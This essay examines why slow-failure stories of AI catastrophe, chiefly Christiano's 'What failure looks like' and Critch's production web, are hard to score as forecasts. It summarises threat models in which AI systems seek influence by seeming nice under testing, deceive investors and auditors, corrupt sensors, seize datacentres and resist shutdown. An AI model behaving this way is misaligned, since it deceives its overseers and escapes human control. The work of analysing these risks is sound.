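# Why slow-failure stories about AI are hard to score as forecasts

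## What scoring a forecast requires, and what slow-failure stories leave out

Writers on AI risk have described two broad ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe. In a takeover story, AI systems seize control from people in an identifiable event or over a short period, which a historian could later date to the day or at least the month. In a slow-failure story, people lose influence gradually, and no single event settles the outcome. Profit, competition and convenience lead companies and governments to hand over one task after another, until people can no longer change where things are heading. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is a well-known example. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call their version gradual disempowerment in the conference paper *Position* (2025). Their thesis is that economies, cultures and states stop serving humans once they no longer need human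 labour and thought.

Some slow-failure stories are now old enough to compare with events, but they are hard to score, mostly because they leave out information that scoring a forecast requires.

### Four requirements and a score

A scorable forecast has four parts:

- a proposition, meaning a statement that will turn out either true or false;
- a date by which it must come true;
- resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance that say what observation makes it true or false;
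- a probability.

It is easy to confuse a proposition with its resolution criteria. "Chinese and Japanese forces will clash in the East China Sea" is a proposition. The criteria specify whether a collision between two coastguard boats counts, and whose report of it to trust. The question-writing instructions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) require exact conditions, a date, and a named source for the answer.

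With all four parts in place, a grader can apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a grade. The standard one comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a grade that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. For a single yes-or-no event the Brier score is

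(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% always gets 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.)

For example, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists among its precise forecasts a 1972 prediction that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 that year, so o = 0. A forecaster who had given the claim a 70% chance would score (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and one who had given it 20% would score 0.04. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so forecasters do best by reporting the chance they believe, p = q.

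The 1972 forecast, as worded, gives no probability, so a grader can mark it false but cannot score it. Words like "likely" do not supply a probability, because people read them differently. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (excerpted by Bryan Caplan at Econlib, 2015) recounts that the analyst Sherman Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant. One said 80 to 20 in favour of an attack and another said 20 to 80. No attack came, so the same sentence scores 0.64 on the first reading and 0.04 on the second. Such disagreement is typical. *How Much Better Can We Get* (Tetlock 2016) reports that people take "it could happen" to mean anything from 0.02 to 0.56.

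If a forecast has no date, o can become 1 but never 0, because the event may still happen later. Tetlock and Gardner call a forecast with no time frame absurd, but say sensible people make them because the author and audience share a rough timeline when the forecast is new. Nobody writes that timeline down, and memories of it fade.

Without resolution criteria, whether a forecast counts as true depends on who is grading it. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast has a date range, but the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Criteria can also be hard to apply because data are missing. Another forecast in the same collection predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million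 people in 2000, but the researchers who checked it found figures only for other years and had to guess.

A missing proposition is the hardest gap to notice, because a topic, such as "AI will transform the economy", can be mistaken for one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when its effects show up in productivity or jobs. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

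Sarma and colleagues point out, however, that concrete resolution criteria necessarily narrow the target, so a forecaster is graded on something smaller than what people cared about. The best evidence that scoring works also comes from short-term questions. From 2011 to 2013, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which five research programmes competed on Brier scores over more than 200 questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winning team's best methods were on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Most of that team's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead (as Muehlhauser notes), while a story about the fate of human institutions covers a much longer period.

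### Testing a story against a rival

Readers cannot compute a Brier score for a story that gives no probabilities, but they can still test it if they have a rival account to compare it with. They can use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the story is true divided by its probability if the rival account is true.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow-failure story implies a 60% chance that within five years most large companies will let AI systems approve spending without a human signature. A rival account, in which managers keep firm control of such decisions, implies a 20% chance. If the change happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so a reader who started with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the story against that rival should move to 3 to 4. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and the odds fall to 1 to 8.

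This calculation doesn't use the author's confidence in the story, so the missing probability does no harm. The story only has to make some observations more likely than the rival does. A reader can often judge that from the text, and even a rough "much more likely on this account" shows whether to raise or lower confidence in the story. Tetlock and colleagues ask when researchers should test theories and when they should test theorists, whom the Brier score grades; the likelihood ratio bears on the theory.

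The likelihood ratio has two weaknesses. First, the reader supplies both probabilities, and a reader who already knows what happened can set them almost anywhere, so estimates written down beforehand deserve far more weight. Second, the ratio depends on which rival story is in the denominator. Widespread automated spending might favor the slow-failure story three to one over the account with the cautious managers, but not favor it at all over a takeover story, whose author may expect the same automation in the years before the coup.

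Easy hits should be treated the same way. Muehlhauser's example of a safe forecast is that world population will be above five billion in ten years. When it comes true, the likelihood ratio is 1 because every rival account implies it too, so the result doesn't help us tell which account is right.

### Which part of the story came true

Stories combine different kinds of claims. In a short example, most large firms buy their supplies through AI systems by the 2030s, firms that keep people in the loop lose business to firms that do not, and in the end no group of people can redirect the economy. The first is a setting claim, about the surrounding world. The second is a mechanism claim, about what causes the harm. The third is an outcome claim, about how things end.

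Claims about a story's setting can usually be checked first. Rival accounts are also most likely to share these claims, since an optimist about AI can expect automated purchasing just as readily as a pessimist. The outcome can be checked only at the end, and in a catastrophe story there may be nobody able to score it. The early record of any such story therefore consists largely of claims about its setting, and a reader impressed by them can easily come to trust the story's mechanism too, although nobody has tested it yet.

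A grader also has to decide whether to read a claim strictly, taking the words literally, or charitably, taking the most defensible thing the author could have meant. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Read strictly, that was false by a wide margin in 1980. In an earlier study of old AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found that Simon had added in the same passage that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Read charitably, the claim is a much milder forecast about which jobs would remain. That reading does not obviously make the sentence true, since Simon still wrote that machines would be technologically capable of the rest, but it changes what a grader should check.

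Different readings of the same predictions can produce a large gap in scores across a whole book. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* split the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Armstrong later described the results for 2009 as roughly evenly divided between right and wrong. Kurzweil's own assessment was more favorable. One possible explanation, offered by a commenter on the results, is that charitable interpreters will call a vague prediction basically true and less charitable ones will not, which requires no bad faith from anyone. A sensible grader therefore gives both a charitable and a strict verdict, since the vagueness doesn't matter if the two agree.

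### Three obstacles

Slow-failure stories run into trouble on dates, on mechanisms, and on how freely their authors can reinterpret them.

Slow-failure stories lack dates because, unlike takeover stories, they are by design without a natural event to date. The moment that matters most may also leave no trace. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the point at which people die from an earlier point of no return, after which no plausible way out remains. He allows that the point of no return may already have passed, and no observation on any particular day would settle whether it has.

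The word "gradual" does not supply a date either, and it misleads many readers about the pace. Mowshowitz says it means gradual compared with the standard takeover scenario, and does not mean a large number of years. Benjamin Todd, whose summary of the thesis Mowshowitz discusses, suggests five to ten years, and Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could arrive even sooner. A reader who imagines most of a century will misjudge what counts as early evidence. To score even a forecast of "five to ten years", a grader needs to know when that period starts.

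The mechanisms in slow-failure stories are also hard to score because they predate AI. Firms already cut costs, lobbied governments and replaced workers with machines. If a grader sees more of this, the observation fits both the slow-failure story and the rival account in which AI is one more technology that markets absorb, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. Data showing little change don't settle the question either. Sarma and colleagues write that figures on AI adoption and productivity "cut both ways". People took up the technology at record speed, but a study of Danish workers found little effect on the labour market through early 2024. That could mean AI spreads slowly, or it could equally be the usual lag, since electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. To separate the accounts, an author would have to name something that happens in the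 slow-failure story but not in ordinary economic change.

The freedom to reinterpret is an old problem in political forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues describe two standard defences of a failed prediction: that the event almost happened, and that it will happen eventually. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts, especially those with a strong need for closure and simplicity, used the first to protect their forecasts. Someone who writes an undated story never needs the second, because there is no deadline to miss. Some restatement is honest. An author who clarifies a claim before the relevant events, rather than after them, has made a better forecast, which graders can score from the day of the clarification.

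### Scenarios are not predictions

People who write slow-failure stories can reasonably reply that they never meant to predict anything. They wrote to show a possibility, so that people could prepare for it or prevent it. Climate researchers have made this case most explicitly. *Emissions Scenarios* (2000), a report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, calls scenarios "neither predictions nor forecasts", and the panel declined to assign probabilities to the ones it published. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) argue in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Defence planners also prepare for contingencies they think improbable, and their plans aren't judged wrong if the war doesn't happen.

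The reply is correct but incomplete. Any detailed story is improbable because each added detail might not happen, and an author who labels a story as an illustration has not predicted that it will happen. Grading such a story as a point forecast would be unfair and would mostly teach authors to be vague.

But the defence covers only the use that the author claimed for the story. Under the definitions in the IPCC's *Working Group II* report of 2001, a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely". The panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) also distinguishes forecasts, which indicate the outcomes considered most likely, from scenarios, which carry no likelihoods. By these definitions, an author who introduces a slow-failure story as the way things will probably go has published a forecast.

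The defence also stops applying if someone later credits the story with having been right. Events since publication can support the story only if other events could have counted against it. Whoever gives the credit, whether the author or a reader, therefore has to do what the author was originally entitled to skip, and say which claim came true, on which reading, and what a rival account would have led people to expect instead.

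## Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019): a story without dates that its readers and author could restate

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then worked at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* in March 2019 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. He thought AI catastrophe would probably not match the usual picture, in which one powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and he set out to describe something more realistic. In the comments he wrote that he was mostly aiming to describe "what I think is in fact most likely to go wrong". That makes the post at least partly a forecast by the IPCC's definitions, so readers can fairly ask how to grade it.

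The forecast applies only if people fail to solve intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their makers want. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve this well enough to avoid catastrophe, so a good future doesn't count against the post. A bad future counts for it only if a failure of intent alignment caused it, and that may be hard to establish even afterwards.

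### Whimper and bang

Part I starts with the limits of trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for what will persuade him. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't rely on these methods, because they can't quickly measure whether the help succeeded. Christiano lists other pairs, such as reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources.

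Machine learning makes it much easier to search for actions that move a measured number. Institutions will therefore give AI systems proxies such as profit or the number of complaints, measurable stand-ins for what people care about. The proxies work at first, and people patch them when they fail. As the systems become more complex, patching becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people leave that to trial and error too. In the end, human intentions no longer determine society's course. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

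In Part II, training tries out huge numbers of policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own purposes will also score well if it understands that good performance is a way to get influence. Testing for good behaviour may then just select for systems that are good at seeming nice. These systems stay useful as long as that gains them influence. At some point society becomes unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once, and the systems' incentives change. Christiano guesses that the breakdown, which he calls "going out with a bang", would come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, with one failure setting off the next. In a quieter variant, military leaders issue an order and find that no person or machine carries it out.

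The post therefore contains both a slow-failure story and something close to a takeover story, and Christiano expects the two problems to interact. He sees no sharp distinction between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that was never pursuing the proxy.

### Twelve claims

The table lists eleven claims from Part I and one from Part II. The third column gives whatever *What failure looks like* offers instead of a date or threshold.

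| Claim | Type | Date or threshold | Could it be resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning widens the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals | Mechanism | None | In part, by testing AI systems on matched pairs of tasks |
| Corporate profit comes to rest mostly on manipulation, captured regulators, extortion and theft | Mechanism | "Eventually"; "mostly" | In part: courts record theft and extortion, but people disagree about what counts as manipulation |
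| Advisers manipulate investors into thinking they have had an impact | Mechanism | "Eventually" | Only with independent audits of what the money did |
| Law enforcement creates a false sense of security and suppresses complaints | Mechanism | "Eventually" | In part, by comparing police figures with independent surveys |
| Legislation succeeds by undermining people's ability to perceive problems | Mechanism | "Eventually" | Hardly, since the graders would be among the people affected |
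| People overcome early problems with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions | Setting | "For a while" | Yes for each repair, but not for when repairs stop working |
| People get richer | Setting | "For a while" | Yes, from income data |
| Populist pushes for reform are not well directed | Setting | "May"; "in general" | The push, yes; its direction, only with agreed criteria |
| States that put on the brakes fall behind economically and militarily | Mechanism | "Rapidly" | Yes, if one state brakes and its rivals don't |
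| Millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals oppose large-scale repairs | Mechanism | "Eventually" | In part, if investigators can trace the opposition to AI systems |
| People lose any real ability to influence society's trajectory | Outcome | "Ultimately" | Not without an agreed measure of influence |
| Automated systems fail together and society cannot recover (Part II) | Outcome | A period of "heightened vulnerability" | Yes, if anyone is left to do it |

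In the claim about corporations, "mostly" could mean most profit, most revenue or most firms, although it sounds like a threshold and so makes this claim look like the most checkable of the four about institutions. Read strictly, the claim requires more than half of corporate profit to come from manipulation, regulatory capture and crime, which would be astonishing and easy to recognise. A more charitable reading is that a growing share of profit comes from steering customers against their own interests, and critics of business were making that complaint long before 2019.

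In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it was a prediction about AI at all or "just a description of current events". Tobias Baumann called the problems perennial ones that advanced AI might make better or worse. Christiano answered that "machine learning" largely refers to technologies that try a bunch of things and do more of what works, so more machine learning means more of the same pressure. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the prediction one about quantity. To grade it, someone would need to know how much manipulation or regulatory capture there was in 2019, and the post gives no such baseline.

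The claim about investors is harder to check because the victims can't report the harm. In the story, investors "own" (Christiano's quotation marks) shares in increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers persuade them that they are succeeding. Ownership records would look normal. A grader would have to compare what investors believe about their projects with what an outside auditor finds, and would have to trust the auditor's AI tools.

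This kind of failure has already happened in policing, where officers gamed the crime statistics system CompStat and eventually got caught. A grader could compare police figures with surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime, and count a widening gap as evidence for the claim. This test is difficult because Christiano expects law enforcement to optimise people's reported sense of security as well.

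The claim about legislation is the hardest to score. Christiano expects that laws will eventually appear to succeed because people have become less able to see problems and have been given convincing narratives about where the world is going. If that happened, voters and experts would report that things were fine, so their reports couldn't distinguish this outcome from real success.

Ben Pace's *Distilling the Discussion* (2020), a summary of the post and its comments, makes the pattern more explicit. In Pace's version, GDP rises quickly, crime falls, and life satisfaction and approval of Congress go up, while the reality behind the numbers gets worse. These are real predictions, and a decade of falling approval for Congress would count against them, but Christiano never mentioned approval of Congress. Pace also described people's lives as miserable despite the good numbers, whereas Christiano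 wrote that people "really will be getting richer for a while". Pace warned that the summary was probably most often wrong where it was more concrete than the original.

### How "eventually" carries the timing

The word "eventually" appears six times in Part I, including once in each of the four claims about institutions. "For a while" appears twice, once for the period in which people can still fix things and once for the period in which they get richer. Together, the two phrases cover every possible year, so no year can count as a miss. If regulators catch a fraudulent AI system and tighten the rules, the world is still in the "for a while" period, and if they fail to, it has reached the "eventually" period.

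A reader can see what this costs by putting in some invented rates. Suppose the story implies a constant chance h each year that large-scale repairs visibly stop working, and a rival account implies no chance at all. After n years in which repairs still work, the likelihood ratio for the story against the rival is

(1 − h)ⁿ

With h at 1%, seven such years give a ratio of 0.93, which is hardly any evidence. With h at 5% the ratio is 0.70, and with h at 20% it is 0.21, which would lower a reader's probability from 50% to about 17%. A constant rate is too simple, since the danger presumably depends on how capable AI is rather than on the year. But Christiano gave neither a constant rate nor one that varies with capability, so a sympathetic reader can assume 1% and a sceptic 20%, and they will disagree about what the years since 2019 have shown.

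Christiano also wrote that there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that the world has gone wrong. This is a claim about agreement, so the point of no return could still fall in a particular year, even if people argued about it forever. He expects real ambiguity among intellectual elites, partly because the forces taking control from people will for some time resemble corporate lobbying and the ordinary trouble of getting agents to serve the people they work for.

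If Christiano is right, forecasters can't settle the question as they often settle broad ones, by naming a trusted source or polling a panel of experts, because his story implies that experts will be divided. Nor would their disagreement favour his story over its rivals, since experts also commonly disagree about things that turn out well. And because he wrote "may", a clear moment of recognition wouldn't refute him.

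Part II treats warning signs similarly. Christiano thinks society might not respond until it has a clear warning shot, and that if people are good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to warn them. That could easily be true, but it makes the account compatible with both a run of medium-sized AI accidents and none at all.

Some observations would still count against Part I. A country could restrict AI heavily for years and keep its economic and military position. AI systems could also be as good at helping a voter think about his vote as at winning it, which would close the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals. Christiano conceded to Baumann that AI need not have a comparative advantage in easily measured goals. The claims that heavy restriction would weaken a country and that AI will be better at easily measured goals are the most useful in the post for a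 grader, since a rival account could easily imply the opposite of each.

### Room to reinterpret

Christiano begins the post by limiting its scope. He writes that with fast enough progress, his expectations look more like the caricature of a single system taking over, although the basic problems would be the same and would just occur "within an AI lab rather than across the world". Most of the claims in the table could then never be tested, because there would be no long period of automated companies and police forces. Pace defined progress as slow if the world economy does not double within one year before it has doubled within four. This is a good criterion that can be checked against public data, but a grader can use it only to decide which version of the story to grade.

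Near the end of Part II, Christiano writes that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely". That is true of any detailed story, but it means a grader can count a wrong detail only slightly against his story, unless he has said which details it depends on.

An exchange with Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, shows how hard it is to tell which outcomes the story covers. Dai listed five scenarios that seemed to fall outside it. Christiano classed two of them, an AI-run national economy that turns on humanity and a sudden jump in capability, as risk factors that would leave the broad outline unchanged. He classed the other three as different problems. One was AI-powered propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane, which Dai thought was an extreme case of the story's "getting what you measure". If that happened, a careful reader would count the story as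 correct, but Christiano, going by his 2019 answer, would not.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, returned to the post about a year later looking for examples to quote and found it "all very vague". He couldn't tell from the passage on cascading failures what the automated systems would be doing, which shocks society could recover from, or whether AI had to control the military first. He became less confident in the scenario. Rohin Shah also thought the post had few concrete details, but he found it more compelling than other accounts as a description of the future.

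Ngo's reaction can be defended, even though a vague claim is more likely to be true than any precise version of it. People often believe a story partly because they assume that someone has worked out the details, so a reader who goes back and finds none has lost a reason for believing it.

### What later versions added and dropped

The most important restatement came in the comments, where Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected that Christiano's phrasing misled readers into thinking his scenarios involved no robot armies taking over the world. The news site Vox had just described the first scenario as one of human irrelevance. Christiano agreed that Part II involved military force and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

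He then conceded that Part I was misleading too. It described the last period in which people could have done something, and to an onlooker that period "could be pretty brief". He wrote that if there were a Dyson sphere (a structure built around a star to collect its energy) by 2050, it wasn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He expected a robot takeover perhaps on the order of a year after things went wrong. He called the last sentence of Part I, which has humanity spreading through the stars with its current values as one force among many, the "worst offender".

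The restatement made the pace and the ending much more definite, but it removed the reading that had made Part I distinctive, in which people fade into irrelevance without a takeover. The gradual decline is now short and leads to an event that could be dated. Christiano later went further in a remark that another commenter quoted under the post. He regarded catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and thought power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent.

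Sam Clarke took up the question of permanence. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, called Part I "quite thin on some important details" and asked why people wouldn't simply reverse course. The answer was a set of five mechanisms:

- competition that punishes any company or government that abstains from AI;
- powerful people who profit from the systems and lobby to keep them;
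- real uncertainty about whether anything is wrong;
- dependence on AI, along with the loss of the skills needed to replace it;
- resistance by the AI systems themselves.

Clarke's version is easier to grade because some of these mechanisms have observable effects. In a world where AI systems do most of the work of doctors and lawyers, Clarke expects societies to close most of their medical and law schools to save money, which anyone could check by counting the schools. Clarke also offered historical precedents, the closest being the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Each tribe gained from trading land for guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but the Māori as a whole lost control. Records of land ownership show the decline, so people can evidently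 date and measure a slow loss of influence, at least afterwards and from outside the losing side.

Clarke left out Part II and gave no dates for AI. Clarke also made the ending less definite by listing four possible end states, from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which the proxies turn out to capture much of what people value. A claim that covers all four can hardly be wrong. Clarke thought Christiano meant the third, in which the world is better than today's and human values are one of many forces. That reading closely follows the sentence about the stars, which Christiano had already disowned in the comments.

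Readers also disagreed about what kind of AI the story was about. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) summarised Part I as a story about increasingly powerful special-purpose AI. A commenter under Pace's summary insisted that the systems in Part I were not narrow at all. Clarke considered both possibilities and thought people would have better prospects if the systems were narrow, because a system with a bounded task has less reason to plan against the people who might switch it off.

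Christiano's next version, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), is a single continuous narrative, posted after Andrew Critch published a similar account. In it, AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction, then design drones and choose investments. The early failures are specific events, such as a financial adviser putting a client into a Ponzi scheme and a factory colluding with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People fix each problem by adding cameras, audits and penalties for anything that later turns out to be fraud. Drones become so dangerous that every city needs automated defences, and new rules then bring them under control. People end up healthier and happier by every measure they have, but understand less and less of what protects them. Finally the machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the datacentres and stop or kill anyone who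 would intervene, leaving everyone else dead or powerless.

This version has numbers and an order of events, which the 2019 post lacked. Christiano guessed that it would take 3 to 30 years to get from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity, by which he meant the point at which AI-driven change becomes explosive, and he centred the story on 3. He didn't fix the starting point, noting that the figure depends on where one draws the line for "kind of weird". He also put the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on three counts: alignment is harder than he expected, society copes better, and the outcome is worse. These percentiles measure how far the story is from his central guess, not how probable it is. If the three counts were independent, the chance of a world at least that extreme on all of them would be between 0.1% and 0.8%, but they are surely related, and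 he gave no combined probability.

The later story drops much of Part I. It has no police who hide their failures, and corporate fraud is an early problem that people mostly solve. The influence-seeking systems of Part II hardly matter, because Christiano assumed that this side of the problem would be surprisingly small. The competent response is also a large change from 2019, and he doubted it himself. He thought another family of stories was likely too, in which AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft and civilisation collapses much earlier. A reader can therefore find support for the whole body of work in either the success or the breakdown of AI regulation.

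In his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson likened one version of its thesis to Christiano's whimper. He sorted the possible stories by whether the AI systems are misaligned and whether everyone loses power or only most people. He found versions convincing if they relied on misalignment or ended with a few humans in charge. He guessed that every human losing power even though alignment had been solved was ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The version he likened to Christiano's falls in between, with AI systems that don't seek power but are persistently somewhat misaligned. He thought this might be plausible but wasn't convinced.

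Stating who loses power and giving a ratio between versions made the story more precise, but the restatements dropped the mechanism in Part I, the gap between what people can measure and what they want. This omission matters in the case of investors. Davidson argues that people will still own capital after wages disappear, and that superhuman AI can invest it for them unless misaligned systems sabotage the work. In Christiano's story, investors also own everything, but their advisers deceive them. The two disagree about whether rich people will be able to get truthful advice from AI, which a researcher could start testing now by checking AI financial advice against later results.

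Davidson also doubts that the in-between level of alignment would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment during the slow failure. They would either help solve alignment or turn out to be misaligned enough for a familiar takeover. Shulman made much the same argument to Christiano in 2019. If they are right, the world in the purest slow-failure story would soon turn into something else, and a grader would have only a short time to observe it.

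### A backlash that can be scored either way

Events in late 2026 offer a plausible test of one sentence in Part I. Christiano wrote that large populist pushes for reform may come, but that most "won't be well-directed". In October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In the midterm elections the next month, voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Hashim judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

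Someone who wants to score this as a hit can point out that the ballot measures restricted buildings, while Christiano worried about what AI systems optimise and who can still correct them. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, which suggests that some of the construction will move elsewhere. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) noted little consensus among the winning Democrats and expected the party to fracture under the pressure to deliver.

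The case for scoring the story as a miss is about as strong. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, a concern very close to the problem Christiano described. The proposals in Congress are more specific than the ballot measures. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) lists enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. It also describes a draft bill that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. The bill would apply to automated extortion and theft, but not to lawful manipulation.

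Even the size of the push is open to argument. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a New York Times and Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites another poll in which 56% called them a crucial or major factor. The two polls asked different questions, and a grader who had not chosen between them beforehand could use either. A defender of the post can also say that the test came too early, because Christiano placed these pushes in a world that was already going off the rails.

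The evidence so far barely counts for or against the sentence. Voters would probably resist data centres near their homes even if AI were just another industry, so the ballot measures have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The proposals in Congress could be better evidence for distinguishing between the accounts, but they aren't law. Vetoes, the Senate's 60-vote rule and divisions among Democrats may stop many of them, and a veto wouldn't show that the push behind a bill was badly aimed.

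Someone could still set up a fairer test by writing down the criteria now. A grader could classify every AI law that Congress and the state legislatures enact between January 2027 and January 2029. A law would count as well directed if it restricts what AI systems may decide or requires outsiders to test them, and as badly directed if it deals only with sites, electricity or taxes. The claim would count as true if fewer than a third of the laws were well directed. People could reasonably dispute the categories and the threshold, but they would do so before knowing the result.

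### Revision and evasion

Forecasters should revise their stories, and ignoring good objections to keep a clean record would be worse. Christiano called the 2021 version the latest in "a long journey of gradually-improving stories" and expected it to change again. Christiano, Clarke and Davidson were mostly responding to arguments from other researchers. Their changes did not look like attempts to rescue a failed prediction, since no event had proved them wrong.

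Revision and evasion differ in how they handle the probabilities. Suppose a family of stories contains a 2019 version, which gives an 80% chance that efforts at reform stay badly directed, and a 2021 version, in which society copes well and which gives that result only 20%. A rival account gives it 50%. These numbers are invented, like the assumption that a reader starts out believing the two versions equally. The family as a whole then gives badly directed reform a probability of

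0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

which is exactly what the rival gives. Whatever happens, the family gains nothing on the rival.

A defender who chooses the version after seeing the result can claim support from either outcome. If reform goes badly, the defender cites the 2019 version and claims a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If reform goes well, the defender cites the 2021 version, which gave that result 80%, and claims 1.6 again. Real evidence can't support a story whatever the outcome. The defender gets 1.6 both times by using the probability from the best version instead of the average over the versions.

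If reform goes well, an honest reviser raises their confidence in the 2021 version from 50% to 80% and lowers their confidence in the 2019 version to 20%. The result still doesn't favor the two versions together over the rival, but it makes their next prediction more specific, because the reviser now puts most weight on a world in which regulation works until the sensors fail. The reviser also keeps the 2019 version's poor score on record.

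A revision should rule out something the old version allowed, before the relevant evidence comes in. Christiano's reply to Shulman met that standard. He made it early and in public, and it committed him to a short interval and a violent end. Davidson's ranking also meets it, because it would count heavily against the ranking if people solved alignment and every human still lost power. The 2021 story only partly meets it. The story gives a more definite course of events, but its author would have found a wider range of social responses unsurprising.

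Some readers of the original post miss its later revisions. Clarke spent about 70 hours on the clarification and still attributed to Christiano an ending that Christiano had already withdrawn. The post still contains the sentence about spreading through the stars, and the concession is several replies down in a thread of more than fifty comments.

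## The production web (2021): a mechanism that looks like ordinary market competition

In Christiano's post, society drifts because people aim AI systems at things that are easy to measure. Andrew Critch, then an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, built a slow-failure story around competition between companies instead. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several ways humanity could die out because of AI without any single person, company or machine being the cause. The main one, which he calls the production web, has a clearer chain of causes than Christiano's story, but economists would also expect most of the early steps from any successful business technology.

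### How the web forms

The basic version goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing firms turn it into software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly.
2. The software replaces managers in nearly every industry, sometimes even chief executives. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the others follow.
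3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they negotiate fastest. Joined by manufacturers that use robots, they become able to operate with no input from companies outside the group. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies, who leave with "very generous retirement packages".
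4. Waiting for human-run banks wastes time, so the companies switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail, and audits tell them little.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so nobody can show the harm to consumers that antitrust law looks for.
6. People realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are too well defended, and too necessary for daily life, to shut down.
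7. Resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, run down until people can no longer survive.

Ordinary automation could easily produce the first three steps. Someone who thinks of AI as one more powerful technology can also expect software to take over management tasks, slow adopters to lose business, and automated firms to trade with each other. Even a supply chain with no workers would fit both accounts, as long as its owners could still direct it and collect the profits.

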